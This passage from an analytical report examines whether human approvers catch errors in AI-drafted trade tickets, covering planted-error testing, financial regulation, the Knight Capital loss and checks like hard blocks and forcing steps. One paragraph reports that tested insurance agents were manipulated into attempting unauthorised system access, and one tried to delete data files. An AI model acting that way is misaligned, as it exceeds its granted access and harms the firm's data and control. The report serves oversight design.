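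Some industries have to run tests like this. US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The best data come from airports. Software called threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she has to inspect the bag again without the planted image.

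Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About 2.9% of bags had one. The researchers compared screeners' scores on the planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

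However, screeners found the item in only 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that somebody who catches 90% of planted threats will catch 90% of real ones. For a trading firm, planted errors are probably a good way to compare mornings with afternoons, or one AI model with the next, but the detection rate may overstate how many real errors approvers catch.

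Scoring individuals takes many more plants than scoring a team. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 plants per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for a first impression. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend if the score has consequences for the person, took 214 plants on average. In the invented test, each of the four approvers sees about 30 plants, so an approver who catches 22 and one who catches 17 may well be equally good.

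### Spotting the plant instead of the error

Approvers may learn to recognise planted errors. Airport screeners have said they can sometimes spot the fake bombs projected into X-ray images because a bomb can look artificial, for instance when it lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 of these images. Such flaws appeared in almost one image in six and made the threat easier to find, but the researchers estimated that without them, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

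That is reassuring for airports but may be less so for trading desks. An odd angle only hints at a plant, whereas a ticket number out of sequence or a missing link to the chat could identify every plant with certainty. A firm can test for this by planting some tickets that contain no error. If approvers query these more often than ordinary correct tickets, they are recognising plants by something other than the error.

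Old planted errors also need replacing. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, yet the hit rate rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from screeners getting better and how much from their recognizing familiar images.

### Alertness and trust

Frequent plants also make people more likely to catch errors, because errors become less rare. Six plants a day on the invented desk would raise the share of wrong tickets from 0.2% to 0.7%. If the firm keeps planting at that rate, approvers should catch more of the real errors too. But if it stops after a month, their detection rate will probably fall, and the test result will then overstate it. One plant a day would affect their alertness much less, but planting 120 errors would take nearly six months.

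Feedback can also mislead approvers. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who encounter threats only as plants may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no plant. An approver who queries a ticket and learns that it wasn't a test could make the same mistake, so when she queries a real ticket, the screen should show only that the ticket is on hold.

A firm can tell its approvers that it plants errors and how it scores their responses, and keep only the timing and content secret. Planting errors without telling approvers could damage trust, particularly if they first hear about it when a manager criticises their score. The airport's screeners knew that the software was monitoring them, and their results still predicted how they did in covert tests. Some approvers will be more careful if they know about the test, which is another reason to treat the detection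 rate as optimistic.

How managers use the scores probably matters more than the deception. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion column, recommends using measurements of reviewers to develop the reviewers, not to punish them. This also makes statistical sense, because a fair individual score requires many plants. Punishment would give approvers a reason to warn each other about plants, and to query every slightly odd ticket until the desk can't get its orders out.

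### The missing results from finance

No bank, broker or asset manager appears to have published the results of a planted-error test on AI-generated trade tickets. But BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* suggests that a bank might occasionally insert an incorrect AI output to see whether a call-centre worker passes it on.

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 34% named automation bias as the human factor that most threatened their AI safety framework, the most common answer. But WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports a study in which only one bank in five used tools to formally monitor whether human checks on generative AI were effective. Among the largest banks, four of the six that answered tracked measures such as hit rates, escalations and error detection. These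 measures may not be true detection rates, since a bank can calculate an "error detection" figure from only the errors it happens to notice.

AI companies have the same gap. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and Mengesha work, has planted failures in the work of AI agents to test the software that monitors those agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what that software flags.

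## What regulators ask of human approval

No rule in the US, the EU or the UK appears to require a firm to measure how many wrong tickets its approvers catch. The binding rules on trading require automatic limits on orders. Guidance on AI asks firms to make sure human oversight works, but mostly leaves them to decide how to show that.

### Rules that require automatic limits

The 2010 US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar trading system, or let clients do so under the broker's name. These brokers must have controls that reject an order if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, exceeds limits on price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must manage these controls itself, so a client can't raise the limits.

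The rule contains no procedure for overriding a rejection, though a broker can change a limit. Soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can dismiss, don't reject anything, so they probably don't satisfy the rule alone.

People watching a screen can't satisfy the SEC's market access rule. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the first under the rule, Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions relied entirely on people, produced no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. Another system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but they didn't generally read such messages when they arrived.

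A limit can also be too high to count as an effective control. In 2016, the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over controls that included a limit of five million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day.

The EU's equivalent is Article 15 of a technical standard called RTS 6, which the UK inherited when it left the EU. It requires firms that use algorithmic trading to have price collars (which block orders too far from a reference price), maximum order values and maximum order volumes. Unlike the American rule, it also sets conditions for sending a blocked order. The firm may do so only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

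Suppose a firm caps orders at €20 million and the AI turns the client's €5 million into €50 million. The cap blocks the ticket. If the trader insists that the order is right, Article 15 requires two more people to look at it, but it doesn't specify what they must compare it with. If the risk manager only confirms that the firm can afford a €50 million position, the wrong order goes out with three approvals.

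### When a drafted ticket counts as algorithmic trading

Whether RTS 6 applies depends partly on what the approver does. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. An agent that picks a bond, sets the price and executes the trade almost certainly determines such features, while software that only copies a quantity from a client's message doesn't determine that quantity.

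An agent that drafts such an order for a trader to approve falls in between. ESMA has said that using an algorithm only to inform a trader of an opportunity isn't algorithmic trading, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic. A firm could argue that a drafted ticket is just information until the trader accepts it. But a supporting EU regulation treats human intervention as limited when an automated system makes decisions at any of several stages, including generating the order. The firm's argument also looks much weaker if the trader has four seconds per ticket and almost never changes one.

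A firm that relies on human approval to stay outside these rules therefore has particular reason to check whether the approval is real. Applying the limits anyway is safer, since they add little burden.

Neither rule does much to prevent errors in tickets that never become orders on a trading venue. Koch's gas traders agree on deals in chat and then book them, so an order limit at an exchange can't stop a wrong booking. It also can't stop a wrong allocation between two funds after the trade.

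### The AI Act's duty to remain aware

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal text on human oversight of AI, requires companies that provide a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

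Knowing that a system can be wrong does little to stop people from over-relying on it. The students in Skitka's flight experiments knew that their computer aid could be wrong, but many still followed its wrong instructions.

Article 26 gives firms that use high-risk systems the more practical duty of assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time.

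The strictest part of Article 14 concerns systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The requirement for separate verification is valuable, and most four-eyes rules lack it. Two approvers who read the same AI-written ticket on the same screen would struggle to meet it.

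But these duties generally don't apply to trade tickets. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but not drafting or executing trades. Even for the listed uses, the duties have not begun. An amending law has moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. Article 14 is a useful model for an approval step, but a bank is probably mistaken if it cites Article 14 as the rule that governs its ticket approvals.

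### The FSB's draft and final guidance

The FSB's guidance is more relevant because it covers AI agents that execute financial transactions, but it isn't binding. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the final text of 15 October as 12 voluntary practices that firms can adapt to their size and risks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) similarly calls it a toolkit.

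In the June draft, the FSB proposed controls on agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' money. Firms could require human approval, or two authorisations, for transactions above a certain value. They could deny agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment. They could also keep a record of everything the agents do.

A value threshold can fail on AI-written tickets because the value on the ticket may be wrong. Suppose a firm requires a second approval above €10 million. If a client asks for €50 million of bonds and the AI writes €5 million, the order doesn't get a second approval. The same happens if an agent splits the €50 million order into ten tickets of €5 million, even though the ticket values are correct. The firm can catch split orders by adding up a client's orders over the day, but to catch a wrong value it has to take the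 value from the client's message.

The draft's advice on approvers is better than most. The FSB wanted firms to assess whether the people overseeing AI are effective and to reward them for the quality of their decisions. It also wanted each system in use to be monitored by staff who hadn't helped build it. And it told firms to investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which it called rubber-stamping.

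Such an investigation is worthwhile, but it needs more than the approval record, because a careful approver and a careless one can have the same approval rate.

As one example of how to prevent automation bias, the FSB's draft mentions systems that give confidence scores for their outputs. These scores might increase that bias, because an approver may stop checking the fields with high scores.

The final text is firmer than the draft about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The draft had already listed actions that might need approval, but to set triggers, a firm must decide in advance which tickets a person has to see.

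Triggers also imply that people don't have to see every ticket. If triggers selected a fifth of the invented desk's 1,200 daily tickets, the approver would check 240 and her load would return to 0.75. But only the automatic limits could catch errors in the other 960. A trigger based on size alone would select the tickets that those limits already cover best.

The FSB also removed its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". That was a good decision, because the comparison makes it tempting to count the AI as the maker in a maker-checker rule. In the replacement text, quoted by CNA, the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans". An experienced supervisor knows roughly which mistakes a tired junior trader makes, but that knowledge may not help much with an AI's mistakes.

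An agent can also change after the firm has approved it. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's passage about agents whose capabilities change when they get new tools or prompts. An approver may have learned what to look for from an earlier version of the agent.

According to DIGIT, the final report describes a large life insurer that found in tests that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An approver who sees only the agent's finished ticket could hardly have helped, because the ticket doesn't show such actions. To deal with them, firms need access controls and logs of what the agent does.

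### The industry's response

Banks had a chance to influence the final text by commenting on the draft. FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and Spain's banking association among the respondents. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital-markets firms, also replied. GFMA (2026) welcomed the FSB's efforts to promote a consistent and coordinated approach across countries, and said that generative and agentic AI were expanding how its members use AI.

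A consistent approach would help banks that work in several countries, but different desks need different checks. A single rule on minutes per ticket would suit neither a gas trader who books her own deal nor a clerk who releases payments. The FSB therefore asks firms to apply its practices proportionately. But a firm can call almost any approval step proportionate if nobody has measured what it catches. Under a principle such as "oversight must be effective", regulators could let each firm choose its method and still require it to report a result.

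The practices stayed voluntary in the final text, but the FSB strengthened its advice on agents and cited feedback on the draft as one reason.

In discussions with the Bank of England in early 2026, some firms also said that human review was under strain. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes the shape of the FSB's June proposals partly to the limits of human review at scale. The draft describes AI doing much of the monitoring and alerting a person when something looks wrong. People then see fewer tickets, but they depend on the AI to flag problems, and people are bad at noticing what such a system misses.

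### Supervisors in the US, Singapore and the UK

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, covers AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The report warns that agents may act without human validation and approval, or beyond what the user intended. It invites firms to consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. It creates no new duties, and deciding where to put a person does not establish whether that person would catch errors.

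FINRA's existing rules are more demanding. Rule 3110 requires a firm to have procedures for a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) to review its securities transactions and record the review in writing. The principal can do this after the trade and select transactions by risk, so it isn't the same as approving each ticket beforehand. Rule 3120 requires the firm to test its supervisory procedures and report the results to senior management every year.

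The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025, with human oversight among the controls. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in any industry in January 2026. It recommends setting significant checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, and it warns that people tend to trust a system too much after it has performed reliably. This warning applies well to trading desks, where good AI makes errors rare.

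The UK has chosen not to write a separate rulebook for AI in finance. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), first published on 19 October, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the regulator's supervision, its contacts with firms and its AI testing programmes. The examples are meant to help firms apply the existing rules, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Departing from an example doesn't in itself break a rule. But after an expensive error, a firm would find it awkward to explain why it had ignored an example that described its own approval step.

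### Is a recorded approval enough?

None of the main rules or guidance treats a recorded approval as sufficient by itself, but they call for different additional evidence.

| Rule or guidance | Binding on trade tickets? | Evidence beyond the approval |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Yes, for orders in its scope | A yearly review of whether the controls are effective, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive |
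| RTS 6 | Yes, for algorithmic trading | A yearly self-assessment and validation report |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Generally no | A system designed so that people can oversee it effectively |
| FINRA Rules 3110 and 3120 | Yes, for American brokers' securities business | A written record of the review, and tests of the supervisory procedures |
| FSB's June draft | No | An assessment of whether the people overseeing the AI are effective |

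The FSB comes closest to asking for a detection rate, but it does so in a draft that has no legal force. The yearly reviews under the market access rule and RTS 6 mainly concern automatic controls, so a firm could pass them even if its approvers never read the tickets. FINRA's testing duty also covers supervision by people, but a firm could test whether every transaction has a signature without testing whether the signer would have noticed a mistake.

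A manager who wants to know whether an approval step meets these standards should therefore ask for records showing that somebody approved each ticket, which auditors will want anyway, and for evidence that approvers reject wrong tickets when working at their normal speed. That evidence is worth having even where no rule requires it, because approval records can't show whether oversight is "effective" if a supervisor asks.

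The trading rules, Article 14 and the FSB's draft set no minimum time per ticket and no maximum number of tickets per person. Regulators can address workload, and have done so elsewhere. The Federal Reserve ordered GMAC to review its staff's workloads every year after the foreclosure scandal, and the EU limits how long airport screeners can look at X-ray images without a break.

These texts also don't address recomputation. The FSB's draft says that staff should be able to assess an AI's outputs, and Article 14 requires that they can interpret them. Neither requires an approver to see the client's original message or get a price from a source the AI didn't use. An approver can correctly interpret a payment of €4,970,000 without knowing whether the price behind it is a day old.

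### The manager in charge

The UK has the most explicit rules on personal responsibility. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a bank or broker has documented responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that failure, so an approver's mistake doesn't automatically make the manager liable.

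The regime's conduct rules also require senior managers to delegate to suitable people and to oversee the delegated work, which includes approving tickets. A head of trading who chose an excellent approver may still have failed to oversee the work properly if that approver has 24 seconds for a check that takes 90. He would find it particularly hard to defend himself if the shortfall had appeared in his own reports for months. A manager who had tested the approvers, found that they missed stale prices and added a current price to the screen would have good evidence of reasonable steps, even if an error later got through.

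American securities law contains a similar idea. A supervisor accused of failing to supervise has a defence if the firm's procedures could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and if he carried out his duties with no reasonable cause to believe that people weren't following the procedures. A log full of two-second approvals could give him such cause. The market access rule also requires the chief executive to certify the automatic controls each year, but not the quality of human approval.

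Approvers have personal duties too. The UK's conduct rules require most staff at banks and brokers to act with due skill, care and diligence, so an approver who has plenty of time to read a ticket but doesn't can't simply blame the system. But if she has told her manager in writing that she can't check 1,200 tickets a day, much of the responsibility shifts to the manager.

These regimes matter only if somebody has broken a rule. A single wrong ticket that costs the firm €50,000 may not break any. The firm's own managers then decide who was at fault, and no regulator requires them to consider how long the approver had to review the ticket.

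## How to redesign the approval step

An approver with 24 seconds per ticket can't check everything on it, and many of her assigned checks don't need a person. A program can compare two numbers 1,200 times a day without becoming less accurate. A firm redesigning the step should therefore choose a suitable check for each kind of error before deciding what to leave to people.

| Kind of error | Main check | What is left for a person |
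|---|---|---|
| Copied wrongly from the instruction | A program compares each field with the client's message | Messages the program can't read with certainty |
| Calculated wrongly | Separate code repeats the sum from separate data | Differences that rounding can't explain |
| Produced by a wrong model or stale data | A fresh price from another source, with hard blocks on size and price | Products that have no independent price |
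| A poor trade, correctly written down | Limits on position and loss | Judging the strategy before the firm switches it on |

### Comparing and recalculating

Checking a ticket against the client's order is easiest when the order arrives in a structured format. A program can then compare the two field by field, and the firm may not need AI to draft the ticket. If the order is a chat message, the firm can make the AI quote the exact words it used to fill in each field, such as "5m" for the quantity. An ordinary program then checks that these words are in the message, converts them by fixed rules and compares the result with the ticket. If the AI quotes "5m" but enters €50 million, the program finds the mismatch. The program can also hold any ticket whose message contains a number the AI didn't quote, which would catch a missing price limit.

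Fixed rules can't settle what an ambiguous message means. If one client writes "m" for thousand and another writes it for million, the desk needs a table of each client's habits, and a person to interpret messages from clients who aren't in it. For a large or unclear order, the broker can send back a one-line summary and wait for the client to say yes. This is slow and will annoy some clients, but only the client knows for certain what the message meant.

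A few lines of separate code can recalculate the interest, allocations and total payment for the bond order. The code needs its own data, because recalculating with the same stale price gives the same wrong answer. For a barrier option, the firm needs a second pricing model or quotes from several dealers. The FSB's June draft similarly says that, in testing AI systems, a comparison helps most if the other result comes from different data or methods.

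### Setting the hard blocks

The law requires some firms to have hard blocks, but firms mostly choose the limits themselves. To set them, a firm can start with a year of genuine tickets for each client and product, or about 300,000 tickets in all at the invented desk. If one genuine ticket in 10,000 exceeds its limit, the blocks will stop about 30 good tickets a year, few enough for somebody to call the client each time. The firm should then add errors to copies of the old tickets, for example by multiplying quantities by ten or entering the value in the units field, and count how many would get past the limits.

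A limit on value stops a tenfold error only if the intended order was more than a tenth of the limit. Under a firm-wide limit of €100 million, the €5 million order that becomes €50 million passes. A €10 million limit for a client who never buys more than €8 million would stop it. But if this client orders €800,000 and the ticket is for €8 million, only comparing the ticket with the message can catch the error.

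Trade value is also a poor guide for setting limits on shares that hardly trade. The SEC penalised Merrill Lynch for a limit of five million shares, which was 63 times the stock's daily volume. A limit of 10% of daily volume would have been 7,900 shares. Many bonds don't trade every day, so the firm can set their limits as a percentage of the whole issue instead.

For the price, the question is how far the market could plausibly have moved since the last good quote. Over short periods, this distance grows roughly with the square root of time:

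allowed distance = 5 × daily volatility × √(age of quote ÷ length of trading day) + usual difference between dealers

Suppose the bond's price typically moves 0.5% in a day of 510 minutes, the quote is ten minutes old, and dealers' quotes usually differ by 0.15%. The allowed distance is 0.35% + 0.15% = 0.5%. In the earlier example, the software proposed 98.40 when the market had fallen to 97.10, a difference of 1.3%, so the block would stop the ticket. The multiplier of five is only a starting point, and the firm should test it on days when prices jumped.

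If the reference price is missing, the block must hold the ticket, because skipping the test would recreate the problem that disabled Citigroup's warning in 2022. Someone also has to be able to release genuine orders. That person shouldn't be the trader who wants the order sent, and should have to compare it with the client's message first.

### Knight Capital and the missing stop

Blocks that check one ticket at a time can't stop a flood of small ones. Knight Capital lost over $460 million this way in 2012 because of a fault in its router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

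The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. This code counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old code. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server therefore ran the old code and kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled.

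The four million executions averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have stopped very little. Knight had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the best quoted price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these customers' orders had.

Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. Trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop further orders. If the positions had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held several kinds of positions.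 While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that worked, which activated the old code there too.

The loss was about 7% of the unwanted positions. An automatic stop at $100 million would have taken effect after about 40 seconds and, at the same ratio, limited the loss to roughly $7 million. A firm can reverse this calculation to set its own limit. If it can bear a loss of €700,000 and assumes unwinding costs 7% of the position, the automatic stop should take effect at €10 million of exposure beyond what its clients instructed.

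The limit has to add purchases and sales together, because Knight's purchases and sales nearly cancelled out and a limit on the difference would have counted only $350 million. It has to include orders that haven't traded yet, which the position limits on Knight's trading groups left out. And it has to act before orders leave the firm, whereas Knight's monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades and fell behind when volume was high.

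Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A desk that uses AI drafting can add up all the tickets that come from one client message and compare the total with the amount requested. If a client asks for €5 million of bonds, the tickets shouldn't total €50 million, whether the software writes one ticket or ten.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case over the August loss.

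### Judging a strategy before it trades

Limits can keep a bad trade small, even though they don't identify which trades are bad. The agent that looks for telecom bonds might be allowed to hold up to €20 million in total and up to €3 million from any one company, and have to stop once it has lost €200,000. Similar limits would have stopped the AI models in Elm Wealth's game from taking positions of 7 to 12 times their capital.

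Human judgement is most useful before the agent's first trade. A reviewer then has days to study how the strategy would have performed in the past, ask what it does when prices jump, and decide whether the firm wants the risk. The FSB describes a large bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business. The bank postponed the model because it didn't consistently beat the existing one and its training data didn't represent the data it would be used on. An approver reviewing the new model's tickets one by one could hardly have found either problem.

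The Asian Banker reports a similar arrangement at one large bank, where an AI agent proposes fraud-detection rules and analysts approve each one before it goes live. The article treats this as the most hands-on form of oversight, although the analysts approve only the rules, which the system then applies to more than 80 million signals a day. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, but it is unclear how much the analysts' approvals contributed.

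Approval of a strategy should lapse when the model, its data or its tools change, since the person approved something else.

### What the approver should see and do

These checks leave the approver with fewer tickets, so the approval step can require more work on each one. The screen should show the client's whole conversation beside the draft, because a passage chosen by the AI may leave out a later message such as "make it 3". In the news-article experiment described earlier, people who saw the relevant source text caught about twice as many errors as those who saw an AI's explanation.

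The screen should also hide the AI's values until the approver has read the message and entered the side, quantity and account herself. A program then compares her entries with the draft. If she types 5 million and the AI wrote 50 million, the program stops the ticket, even if she would not have noticed the extra zero.

Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. In an influential early test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people recruited online to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

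When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who were shown its answer at once chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing step and 49% for people with no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing steps didn't significantly change accuracy compared with showing the answer at once.

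Buçinca and colleagues stress that people liked the most effective designs least, but the dislike was fairly mild. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing steps and 3.78 without, a difference that wasn't significant. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The benefit also tended to be larger for people who enjoy mental effort, so a desk can't assume every approver will gain equally.

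Newer results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used AI for writing tasks and reviewed the AI's plan. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, though people considered that question more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse. A trading desk should probably ask approvers one pointed question and choose it by how many errors it helps them catch, because they may prefer a less effective question.

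*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a research review, reports positive effects from forcing steps but none from showing the AI's uncertainty. This is another reason to doubt that the confidence scores suggested in the FSB's draft would help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, possibly because thinking harder doesn't help much when people can't look up the answer. If so, forcing questions about a quantity in a client's message should work better than ones about whether a trade is wise.

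Forcing steps take time, so the number of tickets has to fall first. If typing the side, quantity and account adds ten seconds per ticket, it adds 20 minutes a day for 120 tickets and more than three hours for 1,200. A compulsory 30-second wait would add an hour a day for 120 tickets, unless the approver uses the wait to read the client's message.

If the approver does nothing, the ticket should expire without a trade, and rejecting it should take no more clicks than accepting it. The expiry rule needs exceptions, because an unreleased payment can make a settlement fail, and a half-completed hedge may be worse than none. In those cases, the system should hold the ticket and alert a named colleague well before the deadline.

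The approver also needs time to refuse. A desk can give her a hold button that pauses a ticket for five minutes without requiring her to justify the pause to the trader. If a dealer's quote expires during the pause, the trader has to ask for a new one. The desk should record the cost of that delay as a cost of the control, so that nobody blames the approver.

### A second AI as checker

Using a second AI model to check the first would avoid the delay. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. A second model can compare a message with a ticket in seconds and, unlike a program with fixed rules, can read a rambling conversation, but it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

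Kim and colleagues found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. A firm should therefore avoid buying the drafter and the checker from one company, though using different suppliers solves only part of the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the correlation comes from forecasting itself, since an unexpected outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The result is probably a poor guide to how often models share errors in copying, but it's a good reason not to treat a second AI's agreement as strong evidence that a trade will make money.

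Choosing a different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when given instructions about that model's known weaknesses. Using both kinds in sequence helped only slightly.

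A second AI can be worth running as a checker even if it makes some of the same errors as the first. Suppose the automatic checks leave 0.48 wrong tickets a day, and each costs €5,000. A second AI that independently catches 70% of them saves €1,680 a day. If half of the errors come from ambiguities that both models misread, it catches 35% and saves €840 a day, which should still be far more than it costs to run. But if it also flags 2% of the roughly 1,080 correct tickets a day, people have about 22 more tickets to check, about nine of them in the final rush.

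Like the approver, and for the same reason, the second AI should fill in the ticket from the client's message without seeing the first draft. A firm can let the second AI send extra tickets to people for review, but shouldn't let it release a ticket that another check has stopped.

### The invented desk with 120 tickets for people

The hypothetical desk still produces 1,200 tickets a day, but now only 120 go to a person. About 100 of these have a mismatch, an ambiguous message, an unusual size or a product that no program can price. The other 20 are a random sample of tickets that passed every automatic check. At 90 seconds each, the 120 tickets take three hours to check, and one approver's load over the day falls from 3.75 to 0.375.

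The last half hour is still a problem. If 40% of the tickets arrive then, the approver gets 48 tickets in 30 minutes, or about 37 seconds for each. Checking all 48 properly takes 72 minutes, so the desk needs three approvers for that half hour. If tickets arrive at random, the standard queueing formula for several approvers gives an average wait of about a minute and a half with three approvers and about 16 seconds with four. The shorter wait matters if dealers' quotes are about to expire.

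Alternatively, the desk can set an earlier cut-off. One approver can check 20 of the 48 tickets as they arrive and needs another 42 minutes for the remaining 28, so to finish by 17:00 the desk has to stop accepting tickets that need human approval at about 16:18. Two extra approvers for half an hour cost €60 a day at €60 an hour each, so most desks would probably rather borrow two qualified colleagues than turn clients away. A firm whose tickets are all for the closing auction may not find anyone free at that time.

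The selection also makes the approver's task easier, because errors are more common among the tickets she sees. If 0.2% of all tickets are wrong and the automatic checks flag 80% of those, about 1.9 of her 120 tickets contain an error, or 1.6%, which is eight times the rate among all tickets.

### What the unreviewed tickets cost

Under these assumptions, about 0.48 of the day's 2.4 wrong tickets are among the 1,080 that no person sees:

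2.4 × (1 − 0.80) × €5,000 = €2,400 a day

That is about €2.20 per unreviewed ticket. Approvers also miss a few errors in the tickets they review. The table assumes that they stop 90% of the errors a program has flagged and, given 90 seconds, half of the errors it hasn't. It again assumes that an approver who glances at every ticket stops 30%.

| Design | Errors that escape a day | Their cost | Cost of checking | Total |
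|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver for all 1,200, no automatic checks | 1.68 | €8,400 | €480 | €8,880 |
| Automatic checks, people see 120 | 0.67 | €3,360 | €180 | €3,540 |
| Automatic checks, people check all 1,200 properly | 0.43 | €2,160 | €1,800 | €3,960 |

The cost of checking excludes software and the idle time of extra staff. Most of the improvement over the old desk comes from the automatic checks, which a firm could add without dropping universal approval. Properly checking the other 1,080 tickets costs €1,620 a day and saves €1,200 if the average error costs €5,000, so it is worth doing only if the average error costs more than €6,750. The answer therefore depends heavily on the firm's own loss records and on detection rates, which it can measure with planted errors.

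The firm can lower the average cost of errors by capping the value of tickets that skip human review. If the software buys €2 million of bonds when the client wanted to sell €2 million, the position is wrong by €4 million. A 1% move against the firm before anybody notices costs €40,000. With a cap of €500,000, the same kind of error and the same price move would cost at most €10,000, but people would have to review more tickets.

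Some days can also be much worse than the average. In the earlier example, a faulty update makes the AI wrong on 5% of tickets. If the automatic checks can't detect these 60 errors, nearly all of them would get through and cost about €300,000, as much as 90 ordinary days under the new design. The random sample of 20 tickets would probably include at least one of the errors, but if the approver catches half of the errors she sees, her chance of catching at least one is only about 40%. With a sample of 100, it rises to 92%. The larger sample takes an extra two hours to check, which is manageable on the days after an update, provided the vendor announces it.

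### Should a person still approve every ticket?

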